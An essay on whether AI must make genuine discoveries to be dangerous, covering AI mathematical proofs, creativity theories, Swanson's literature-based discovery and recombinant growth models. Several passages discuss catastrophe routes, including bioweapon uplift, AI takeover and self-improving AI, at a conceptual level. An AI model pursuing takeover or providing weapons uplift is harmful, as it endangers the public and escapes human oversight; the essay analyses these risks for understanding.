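# Whether dangerous AI capability requires genuine novel discovery

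## The claim that AI is dangerous only if it can discover

The discovery test is a proposal to judge whether an artificial intelligence is truly general by whether it makes important new discoveries. It came out of arguments about large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to predict text, using a large share of everything people have written. The models can recall and combine much of this writing, but for several years they seemed unable to add to it. This reassured some sceptics about AI risk, because they think that seizing power, making weapons of mass destruction or building ever better AI would each take real innovation. Their opponents answer that a very fast, very skilled AI that can run in many copies would be dangerous even with only existing knowledge.

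### From a podcast question to a forecast

The question behind the test became well known in August 2023, when Dwarkesh Patel put it to the head of the company that makes Claude in the podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Patel said that the models had memorised more or less all of human knowledge but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom, and would see a cure in that connection.

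Amodei conceded that models had made no big scientific discoveries, though he said they showed an ordinary kind of creativity, enough to write a sonnet in the style of a given novelist. He thought their skill lagged behind their knowledge. In biology, where knowing many facts matters more than finding one formula, he guessed that the models were close to putting those facts together.

Eighteen months later, Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on an economics blog, repeated the puzzle and Patel's report that he had heard no good answers. The blogger had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made discoveries but people hadn't asked for them. By February 2025 he found that less clear.

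That same month Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of ideal agents, claimed outright that language models had never done anything important and lacked some kind of thinking that discovery takes. Readers pressed him on what he meant. He could have meant that no model has ever had a scientific insight, or that no model can produce and recognise insights as often as a working scientist does. The second claim is harder to refute with a single lucky case.

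In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) based a forecast on similar observations. He pictured a model's competence as scattered points, each a problem whose solution appears in the training data, with a little generalisation around it. He expected reports of AI innovation to continue but turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. He thought no known line of development would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He also did not expect the models to solve mathematics, but said that if they did, it might invalidate his other predictions.

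### The inference to safety

Hardly anyone writes out the whole argument that leads from these observations to reassurance. It has three steps:

1. Current AI cannot make novel discoveries.
2. Catastrophe by AI requires novel discoveries.
3. So current AI cannot cause a catastrophe.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but nearly all the debate has been about step 1. Patel's question, Wyeth's claim and most of *A Bear Case* concern what language models can do. Step 2 is about what it takes to kill a great many people or overthrow a society, and testing language models will not settle that.

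Arguments often assume step 2 in a different form. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis expects somebody to find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, and expects everyone to die within a year of that. (The researcher Steven Byrnes also looks to a different kind of system.) Ruthenis considers today's models tolerable because they are not AGI, and their failure to innovate is a large part of his case that they are not. The post assumes, without defending it, that only AGI could kill everyone, and this assumption takes the place of step 2 in the argument.

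Ruthenis later saw the gap himself. In *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* (2025), he imagines language models that automate their own improvement without ever becoming general. Such a model might have a 50 per cent chance of completing, in hours, a familiar kind of task that would take a person a thousand years, yet still get a subtraction with two decimals wrong. "I don't know that defeating humanity requires doing anything innovative," he writes. He thinks familiar kinds of planning and skills might suffice, given superhuman speed and billions of copies. He would bet against it, and gives the more dangerous versions of this scenario a probability of about 5 per cent. But he offers no reason for thinking that defeating humanity would take an innovation, so step 2 remains a hunch.

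In his interview with Patel, Amodei accepted step 1 for the models of 2023 but still expected their near successors to be dangerous, even if they discovered nothing. He had just granted that the models had made no big discoveries when Patel asked about his Senate testimony of the week before, in which he had said that models were two to three years from potentially enabling large-scale bioterrorism. Anthropic had spent about six months with specialists going through the whole process of such an attack. Some of the information was easy to look up, and that part did not worry him. Other pieces were scattered across many textbooks, or were practical know-how that no textbook contained. The models mostly failed to supply those pieces but sometimes succeeded, and the trend from older models to newer ones alarmed him. This was a forecast by the head of an AI company, and he himself said the odds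 might be no better than even. His position is still coherent, which means that step 2 is not obvious.

Step 2 has some support. Police forces, security firms and health agencies also know the existing methods, and malicious people have had access to those methods for decades without bringing down civilisation. A catastrophe must therefore need something more. A new idea is a natural candidate, but so are skill, patience, speed and sheer numbers, which AI could supply without discovering anything. Even if an attack does need a new idea, a human group could come up with it and use AI for the labour.

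### What AI had discovered by December 2026

Step 1 held up well through 2025. Late that year Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. The model had actually found solutions already in the literature, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). Ruthenis had predicted this sort of story.

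Seven months after Weil's announcement, OpenAI had a genuine discovery. Its *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* (2026) describes how a general-purpose model, with no special training for mathematics, disproved a conjecture Erdős posed in 1946. External mathematicians checked the proof. According to the company, no AI had previously solved a prominent open problem on its own. In September OpenAI released a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) recounts that on 6 October the company announced 722 manuscripts at once, each solving a well-known open problem.

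In October, a new algorithm also refuted two hypotheses that underlie a good deal of theory in computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n points. The 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses say that no method can lower those exponents, even slightly. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. They state that Claude discovered the algorithm that refutes the hypotheses, and that they then simplified, strengthened and extended it. The algorithm adapts a 1982 method for multiplying matrices, which uses an algebraic identity from 1981. That sounds like recombination, but Alman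 and Vassilevska Williams had already tried approaches of this kind with other identities, without success.

On 18 October an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that a wave may focus very sharply but only briefly, so at a typical moment it is focused far less sharply than in the worst case. Yang Liang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, writes that mathematicians had settled the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019. The model's proof covers all dimensions, relies on a newly constructed auxiliary equation, and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, another central problem of the field. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, was ready the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026)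 announced the result together with a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logical puzzles.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and several separately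 written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own checks found no problems in the original or in a version that Anthropic staff and Claude had cut to about 76,000 lines by 25 November.

Language models have done important things in mathematics, which refutes the old form of step 1 for that field. The weaker claim about frequency also fails there, because models settle open problems by the hundred, which no human mathematician does.

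Critics still dispute what kind of achievement this is. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people understanding and that these proofs do not. Others doubt that the models had any new ideas and credit them instead with an unusual command of old ones. Ruthenis had moved to this second objection before the results came in. He first said that solved mathematics might overturn his forecast, but later argued in *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* that models could automate formal mathematics without being AGI, because they can draw on so many known theorems and tricks that they seldom need to invent one. That may be so, but the theorems are still true, and nobody had proved them before.

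### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Step 2 still matters in two ways, even though step 1 no longer holds for mathematics. Step 2 says that discovery is *necessary* for catastrophe, and people easily mistake this for the claim that discovery is *sufficient*.

If AI can be dangerous without being able to discover anything new, then a model's failure on the discovery test never meant that it was safe, in 2023 or since. Systems that would fail the test today could also be dangerous, including older models, small cheap ones, and those that developers publish for anyone to download and run. A regulator who watched only the few systems able to prove famous conjectures would miss all of these.

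If discovery is not sufficient, passing the test does not prove that a system is dangerous. The Riemann proof started a dispute about this within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who calls the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including making better AI. He compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium at 15 per cent enrichment. Nobody can make a bomb directly from that uranium, but the same process may soon produce uranium that can be used in one.

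Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that such leaps will soon come in AI research too, but denies that this is a reason to raise one's estimate of doom. He points out that superhuman research arrived before AI that can act broadly on its own in the real world, which is the safer order. He admits that this order was lucky, since AI companies are also training their models for autonomy.

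Neither Yudkowsky nor Snider thinks that a theorem about prime numbers is itself harmful. Yudkowsky treats it as a sign of dangerous capability, and a sign can be informative without being necessary or sufficient for that capability. How informative it is depends on whether success in mathematics carries over to AI research, where experiments take time and computing power, and on how long the gap that Snider describes lasts.

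The importance of a discovery is a poor guide to its practical effect. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent of 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 saves about one per cent of the steps, ignoring the overheads of the new method. The result upset a branch of theory but may never speed up any program. Much less important knowledge could have a far greater effect if someone used it to do harm.

### New to whom

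Both steps of the inference depend on the word "novel", and the inference fails if the word changes its meaning between them. A corner-kick routine in football can be new in three senses, and a goal scored from it counts the same in each. The routine is new to the world on the day a coach invents it. When a village team copies it from a video ten years later, it is new to the user, because the team could not do it before. If the team's next opponents have never practised against it, it is also new to the defender, however many professional sides have seen it.

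The discovery test covers only what is new to the world. Specialists already knew the missing pieces that Amodei described, but almost no one else did. An attack that security experts have understood for years can likewise succeed against an organisation that never prepared for it.

Researchers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had. A model that recites alarming facts about a disease gives no uplift to someone who could have found the same facts with a search engine, which is why Amodei thought such demonstrations distracted from the real danger. Uplift also depends on the user's expertise, so the same answer can help a beginner a great deal and an expert not at all.

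Four routes to catastrophe recur in the debate, and they do not all require the same kind of novelty. For biological and chemical weapons, much depends on whether the attacker uses a known agent (a pathogen or poison that scientists have already described) or a new one that someone has designed or altered. With a known agent, the information needs to be new only to the user. Cyberattackers can exploit flaws that nobody has found before, or flaws with a published fix that the victim has not installed. In a takeover, AI systems, or a few people using them, gain control of a society against the will of the rest. People dispute whether familiar means such as persuasion, money, hacking and force would be enough for this, or whether it would require technology that does not yet exist.

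The last route is self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. *4 Scenarios & 2 Modifiers* points out that improvement along existing lines by definition needs no genuine innovation, even though self-improvement seems to depend on discovery. It adds that such improvement can be measured by whether the model's error went down.

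## Whether recombining known ideas differs from discovery

Anyone who says that a proof only rearranges old ideas needs a way to distinguish rearrangements from new ideas. Recombination means making something by combining ideas, facts or techniques that people already have. A novel discovery is a result or idea that nobody had before. One piece of work can be both, since a combination of old parts may itself be new. Sceptics about AI therefore need the stronger claim that some discoveries cannot be made by recombination, and that models cannot make those discoveries.

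### Attempts to draw a line

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes three forms of creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity keeps to the rules of a style or theory and finds possibilities that nobody had tried. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think things they could not have thought before. Chemists, for example, pictured carbon compounds as open chains until August Kekulé proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring.

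Boden wrote that AI can model all three forms, in some cases with impressive results. This includes the third form, which is the obvious place to draw a line between recombination and discovery. A program that can edit its own rules can easily transform its space of ideas, for instance by dropping a rule at random. Most such changes are worthless, and the hard part is recognising the few that have value.

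The historian Thomas Kuhn described a similar boundary in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists spend most of their time on normal science, solving puzzles by methods their field already accepts. Occasionally the unsolved puzzles pile up, the field loses confidence in its framework, and a revolution replaces it. Even words change meaning, as "mass" did when Newton's quantity that is always conserved became Einstein's quantity that can turn into energy. Nobody reaches the new framework just by solving one more puzzle in the old one. But most scientists never take part in a revolution, so an AI confined to normal science could still do most of what scientists do.

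In 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in *The Einstein AI model* that language models mostly do "manifold filling", by which he meant filling the gaps between things people already know. He had been a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything that was not in a book. He thinks AI benchmarks reward the skill he had as a student, whereas a breakthrough takes someone who doubts the textbooks, as Copernicus did. That June, Fortune (2025) reported him saying that mastering the board game Go is impressive, but that inventing it was the bigger challenge.

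Before the mathematical results of 2026 came in, Wolf said he expected AI to produce a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' work, and that this would not meet his standard. But some of his own examples are recombinations. One is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed to use for editing genes. They applied a known mechanism to a goal that biologists had held for decades. (Wolf says this took 25 years, but biologists showed what CRISPR does for bacteria only in 2007, five years before the gene-editing paper.) His idea of an Einstein-level result in mathematics, a connection between unrelated fields that opens a new area of research, is also a combination.

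Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but lack abduction, the step from an observation to a new hypothesis that would explain it. He takes the three terms from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who illustrated them with a bag of beans. If you know that all the beans in the bag are white, you can deduce that a handful from it will be white. If you don't know what is in the bag but draw several white handfuls, you can infer by induction that all its beans are white. If you find white beans on the table, you can guess by abduction that they came from the bag.

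Zahavy's case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory fitted almost every observation. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein instead imagined that a man falling from a roof would feel no gravity. This led him to the equivalence principle, which holds that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy concedes that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, and might even have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. But he thinks it could not have reached the equivalence principle, because Einstein got there by simulating a bodily experience.

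Zahavy's definition of abduction covers both inferring a particular cause and inventing a new rule. The first is ordinary, as when a doctor diagnoses an illness or a language model traces a fault to a line of code. Zahavy grants that ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a few examples each, requires abductive leaps, and OpenAI's o3 model had solved about three quarters of a hidden set by December 2024. That leaves the narrower claim that a system with no experience of the physical world cannot invent new physical axioms. He supports this claim with one historical case and no experiment. He also limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so the proofs of 2026 do not refute it.

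General relativity also fits Kuhn's scheme badly. If Zahavy is right that Newtonian gravity faced no empirical crisis, general relativity replaced it without the accumulated failures that Kuhn thought usually precede a scientific revolution.

### Combination as the source of novelty

Economists have long described innovation as recombination. In 1911, Joseph Schumpeter defined economic development as carrying out "new combinations" of materials and forces that people already had. These included new goods, production methods, markets, sources of supply and ways to organise an industry. He excluded small improvements, remarking that you can add together as many mail coaches as you like and never get a railway. He also distinguished having an idea from carrying it out, and credited the entrepreneur with the latter.

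Brian Arthur extended this to machines in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). A jet engine consists of a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, and each of these consists of simpler technologies. The simplest technologies rely on natural effects, such as the expansion of hot gas. Somebody has to find those effects, so invention is not entirely recombination, though people usually find them with instruments, which are also technologies.

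Schumpeter and Arthur show that combination can produce very large changes, but not that every discovery is a combination. If every discovery were a combination, it would be true that AI "only recombines", but this would not limit what AI could do.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson's 1986 proposal that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome is an unusually clear example of discovery by recombination. In Raynaud's, cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up. Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago with no medical training, made the proposal without treating a patient or doing an experiment. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) sets out the evidence. Twenty-five articles supported the claim that fish oil changes the blood in certain ways, and another 34 discussed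 how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. The two groups almost never cited each other, and nobody had published the conclusion that follows from reading them together.

*EpiphaNet*, a paper about a tool for such searches, reconstructs how Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's. He searched for Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red cells unusually stiff. He then looked for articles about those properties whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. According to *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, however, Swanson did not start from the disease alone. If he already had fish oil in mind, he had made the hardest choice before he searched.

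The pattern is that A affects B, B affects C, and so A might affect C. Swanson and Smalheiser write in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996) that this pattern alone doesn't prove a connection, but suggests one that may be worth testing. Digiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested whether fish oil helps patients with Raynaud's in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil and then exposed them to cold. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31 minutes to 46 after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease, benefited. Cold no longer triggered an attack in five of the 11 primary patients who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil.

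In a journal letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) took the trial as support for his method. The support is modest because chance alone would produce a gap as favourable as five of 11 against one of nine about one time in eight. The Albany doctors also had their own reason to expect a benefit, since fish oil improves the way blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply. Swanson's second example has stronger support. In 1988 he found 11 indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine, and by 1996 more than a dozen research groups had reported supporting evidence.

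By then Swanson and Smalheiser had seven examples and a program to help find more. The program compares the titles of articles on two subjects, drops some 5,000 common words and lists the words that remain in both sets. A person still has to judge which shared words matter, and Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that this takes a high level of expertise. Gordon and Lindsay (1996) replicated the fish-oil discovery with the help of word statistics. Later attempts to automate the judgment show how hard it was. *Extending the mutual information measure* ranked everything that might bear on Raynaud's by the number of shared connections, and fish oil came 1,025th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a program that learned to discard useless connections. It cut the number from 1,852 to 47 and raised fish oil to 45th place.

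### Four tests of the difference

Whether a result follows logically from what people already knew is a poor test for telling discovery from recombination. The Riemann proof would count as only recombination, since Rubinstein found that its theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. But every theorem follows from axioms, so by this test no mathematician has ever discovered anything. Einstein's equivalence principle would count as a discovery because it goes well beyond the observations behind it. The fish-oil link would too, because a chain of influences does not guarantee the final effect. Swanson and Smalheiser found a case where the evidence conflicted. Patient studies suggested that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, while an indirect connection suggested that it might worsen patients' thinking. Hardly anyone would accept a test that counts the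 fish-oil link as a discovery but not the Riemann proof.

The distance between the combined ideas might work better, but it depends on how one measures it. The fish-oil and Raynaud's papers were far apart by citations, though Small and Garfield (1989), in another letter to the same journal, suggested that a third group of papers, on blood, might lie between them. The two literatures were close in subject. Two years before Swanson's proposal, Woodcock, Smith and colleagues (1984), in *Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease*, had tested fish oil on patients with poor circulation in the limbs, a family of disorders that includes Raynaud's.

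General relativity joined gravity to the geometry of curved spaces, which Einstein knew so poorly that he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. The two subjects were far apart for Einstein alone, but together the two men nearly had the right equations within a year. The Riemann proof adapts an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler, related problem. Stepanov's argument relies on a function that vanishes many times at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The new proof gets the same effect from a long chain of theta lifts, a known tool from another part of number theory. Although that tool was far from the problem, the goal was familiar, because mathematicians had hoped for decades to carry ideas over from the simpler problem.

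A third test is whether the work needed new concepts, which is roughly Boden's idea of transformation. Swanson's work needed none, while Einstein needed the idea that matter curves space and time. Nobody can yet tell whether the Riemann proof needed any. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". With help from AI models, Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide that restates the argument in the terms of classical number theory. So far the guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements that it does not prove, so it is still unclear whether the classical concepts are enough.

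New concepts may also emerge only as people work to understand a proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker result, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". If mathematicians find the right concepts while explaining a machine's proof, it will be hard to say who discovered them.

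The last test is whether experts were surprised. There is little sign that the fish-oil link surprised doctors. General relativity did surprise physicists, and Max Planck had advised Einstein not to attempt it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof is mathematics' version of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that commentators at first took for a mistake. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear about it. But most of them already believed the hypothesis, so the shock was largely about who had proved it and how soon. Boden observed that each of her three forms of creativity brings its own kind of surprise. Surprise alone therefore cannot identify the third. Wolf rejects this test altogether, calling Move 37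 a straight-A student's answer to a question set by the rules of Go.

| Test | Fish oil for Raynaud's | General relativity | Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes beyond known premises | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joins distant ideas | By citation, not by subject | Yes, for Einstein | Partly |
| Needed new concepts | No | Yes | Not yet clear |
| Surprised experts | Little | Yes | Yes, mainly by who proved it and when |

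A defender of the line could require a discovery to pass all four tests. Only general relativity, of the three, would qualify. But discovery would then be very rare, since Wolf himself counts only one or two paradigm shifts a year across all of science. An AI that never made one could still do nearly everything that scientists do, presumably including most weapons research. A stricter definition of discovery therefore makes it less plausible that a catastrophe would require one.

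### When people choose among a model's outputs

Another objection is that people make the discoveries, because they decide what to ask a model and which of its answers to keep. If a program printed random letters and a vast staff threw away everything except the occasional valid proof, nobody would credit the program with the proofs. On this view, a language model may be only a version of that program with more information built in.

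Picking one item out of N is equivalent to answering log₂ N yes-or-no questions. A researcher who keeps the best of a thousand model outputs has answered about ten. Picking one particular page of 2,000 characters from all possible strings of letters and spaces would require about 9,500 answers. So when a researcher keeps one such page in a thousand, the model has done nearly all the narrowing down.

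Those last ten answers may be the difficult ones, though. Ten are enough to single out fish oil as the 1,025th candidate for Raynaud's, but getting them right requires either medical judgement or a great many clinical trials.

In mathematics a computer can now do this part. Lean checks proofs mechanically, so nobody had to understand the 17 million lines to know that they were worth keeping. People still chose the question, which generations of mathematicians had marked as important, and a proof checker cannot make that judgment. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that it is easy to produce correct results but hard to produce interesting ones.

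Claude also had guidance from Alpöge, who had two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and steered Claude to the corresponding setting for prime numbers. Claude then supplied much of the technical theory, including the surprising length of the chain of theta lifts. Neither can claim all the credit, and RAND's commentary had predicted that credit for such work would be hard to divide.

How we divide credit for a discovery between a person and an AI matters little for misuse, because a weapon is just as deadly if the person building it chose the question and sifted the AI's answers. It matters more for the concern that AI systems might seize power by themselves, since they would then have to choose their own problems and judge their own results.

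### What a theory of danger needs

Recombination and discovery differ at least in degree, and that may be enough for judging danger. One can ask how many pieces someone had to put together, how many wrong combinations they had to rule out, and how much work it took to check the result. Swanson's link required only two pieces but took a clinical trial to check, while the Riemann proof required a huge number of pieces but a computer could check it in a day.

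A claim that an idea is new should also specify to whom. Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. Swanson and Smalheiser drew a related distinction between public and private knowledge. They could show that nobody had published a connection, but not that nobody had thought of it. Specialists may well know of a dangerous connection and keep quiet about it.

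*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists viruses as weapons among the subjects to which Swanson applied his method, alongside fish oil and migraine. If a program combined two published findings into a workable method of attack, the attack would be just as dangerous as one based on a new discovery.

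## How much can be found by searching combinations of known ideas

Swanson found the fish-oil link by reading two sets of articles together, and nobody has compared more than a tiny fraction of published scientific articles in this way. An AI could make such comparisons far faster than a person. How much it would find depends on how many combinations are useful and how much work it takes to tell them from the rest. Economists have studied both questions since the 1990s to learn how long growth can last if new ideas come from old ones.

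### Pairs multiply faster than ideas

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares research to a plant-breeding station, which crosses existing varieties to get new ones. In the paper's model, an invention combines two existing ideas. If it succeeds, it becomes an idea that inventors can combine with others. One example is Thomas Edison, who thought of lighting homes through an electrical network by combining his light bulb with the system that delivered gas.

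*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, gives an example. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2). If one pair in a hundred is useful, testing every pair yields 49 new ideas, for a total of 149. Those make 11,026 pairs, but researchers have already tested 4,950 of them, so 6,076 are left. Testing these yields about 61 more ideas. The table continues the example, with rounded figures from the third round on, and adds the cost at a million dollars per test.

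| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs | Cost of testing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
| 3 | 210 | 11,000 | $11 billion |
| 4 | 320 | 28,000 | $28 billion |
| 5 | 600 | 130,000 | $130 billion |
| 6 | 1,900 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 7 | 18,000 | 153 million | $153 trillion |

The United States produced $21 trillion of goods and services in 2020. Less than a tenth of that would have paid for round six, but round seven would have cost more than all of it. From round seven on, there are always more pairs than anyone can afford to test, so progress depends on the number of tests. Weitzman's main conclusion was that growth is limited by people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, long before they run out of possible ideas.

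An economy in that position grows at a steady percentage rate, because each success adds to the income that pays for further tests. Steady growth fits the past century better than explosive growth does, but it depends on the share of useful pairs staying the same. If ideas become harder to combine as they grow more complicated, growth can stop. If something makes useful pairs easier to find, as AI might, growth can become explosive. Weitzman described these cases but could not say which one holds.

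### When only the best recipe counts

Counting useful ideas misses how good each one is. The light bulb was valuable because it gave better light than a candle. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, therefore asks how good the best combination of existing ideas is. He calls the ideas ingredients and their combinations recipes. A recipe either includes an ingredient or leaves it out, so N ingredients allow 2^N recipes, which is about a thousand for ten ingredients and about a million for twenty. Most of them are bad. When Paul Romer presented similar calculations at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly objected that most combinations are like chicken ice cream.

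Jones treats the quality of each recipe as a random draw. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, just as the chance of a record temperature today is about 1/K if there are K days on record and the climate is stable. Suppose that quality has an exponential tail, which means that each further step up in quality makes a recipe rarer by the same factor. The chance that a recipe is better than x is then e^(−ax), where a larger a means that good recipes thin out faster. Setting this equal to 1/K gives the typical quality of the best recipe:

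x = (ln K)/a = N × (ln 2)/a, since K = 2^N.

The quality of the best recipe therefore grows in proportion to N, the number of ingredients. Going from ten ingredients to twenty multiplies the number of recipes by a thousand but only doubles the quality of the best one.

With a fatter tail, outstanding recipes are less rare and the gains are far larger. If the chance of beating x is 1/x² (a Pareto tail), the quality of the best of K recipes is about √K, or 2^(N/2) for N ingredients, which is about 32 with ten ingredients and 1,024 with twenty. If the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage each year, quality grows steadily with the exponential tail, but its growth speeds up without limit with the Pareto tail.

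Jones prefers thin tails, partly because the annual numbers of patents and scientific papers have risen so much. With a Pareto tail, each improvement would be large, so a constant flow of them would have been enough for steady growth. His evidence covers the economy as a whole. Patent counts don't measure how quickly harmful recipes become rarer as they become more effective, which a theory of catastrophe would have to account for.

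Jones's result also requires someone to have evaluated all 2^N recipes. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that this is plausible only if people can sort through the possibilities for free and spend money only on the promising ones. If every recipe cost money to try, progress in his model would slow down. The essay cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations hardly ever entered his mind. Just 266 ideas have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, so any searcher, including a very fast AI, would need a similar ability to skip nearly all of them without evaluating them.

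### AI as a guide to what is worth trying

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, gave AI the job of deciding what to skip. In their model AI predicts which combinations will be valuable, as the company Atomwise does when it uses AI to pick molecules for drug research. A researcher who can draw on n ideas has Z = 2^n combinations to choose from, and makes discoveries in proportion to

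(Z^θ − 1)/θ,

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the researcher can search. As θ approaches zero, this formula approaches ln Z, which is proportional to n. Agrawal and his co-authors compare this to starting from something that works and varying one component at a time. Doubling n from 20 to 40 then doubles the number of discoveries. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling multiplies them by about a thousand. AI can also raise n, by finding relevant papers that the researcher would have missed.

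The long-run growth rate then depends on what happens to θ. Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ returns to zero as knowledge accumulates, because there are eventually too many combinations for any search tool to handle. Under this assumption, better AI speeds up discovery for a while but does not change the long-run growth rate. If θ stayed even slightly above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without bound. They chose their assumption partly to avoid this, so we cannot use their model to determine whether AI will cause it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, admit that explosive growth is trivial to get from models like these, and restrict themselves to steady growth.

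The 2026 work divides research into choosing a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. AI has helped most with design. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape a protein will fold into. Agrawal and his co-authors expect human judgement to remain necessary for about ten years, especially where data are sparse. They wrote this in March, before that year's mathematical discoveries, but mathematics needs little experimental data.

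Better designs reduce the number of wasted tests, but a laboratory still can't make more discoveries than the number of tests it runs. One that runs 100 tests a year and succeeds once in a hundred makes one discovery a year. With perfect prediction it would make 100. Jones has also come to emphasise such bottlenecks. According to Agrawal and colleagues, automation in his recent model with Christopher Tonetti raises output only 4 per cent above its earlier path after 20 years and 19 per cent after 40, because the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

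### A loop that pairs ideas at random

People normally give a language model a particular task, so it never compares two facts that nobody thought of comparing. In 2025 the essayist Gwern Branwen proposed a remedy in *LLM Daydreaming*. A program would run the following loop in the background:

1. Draw two concepts at random from a store of text.
2. Ask a model for a connection that isn't obvious, for instance whether the two describe the same problem in different fields.
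3. Ask another model, the critic, to score the answer from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best answers to the store, so that later draws can include them.

Gwern's proposal is very nearly Weitzman's process written as a program. It relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce, just as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to make one up. Gwern thinks combining ideas in pairs is enough, because successful pairs go back into the store and can build up into larger combinations.

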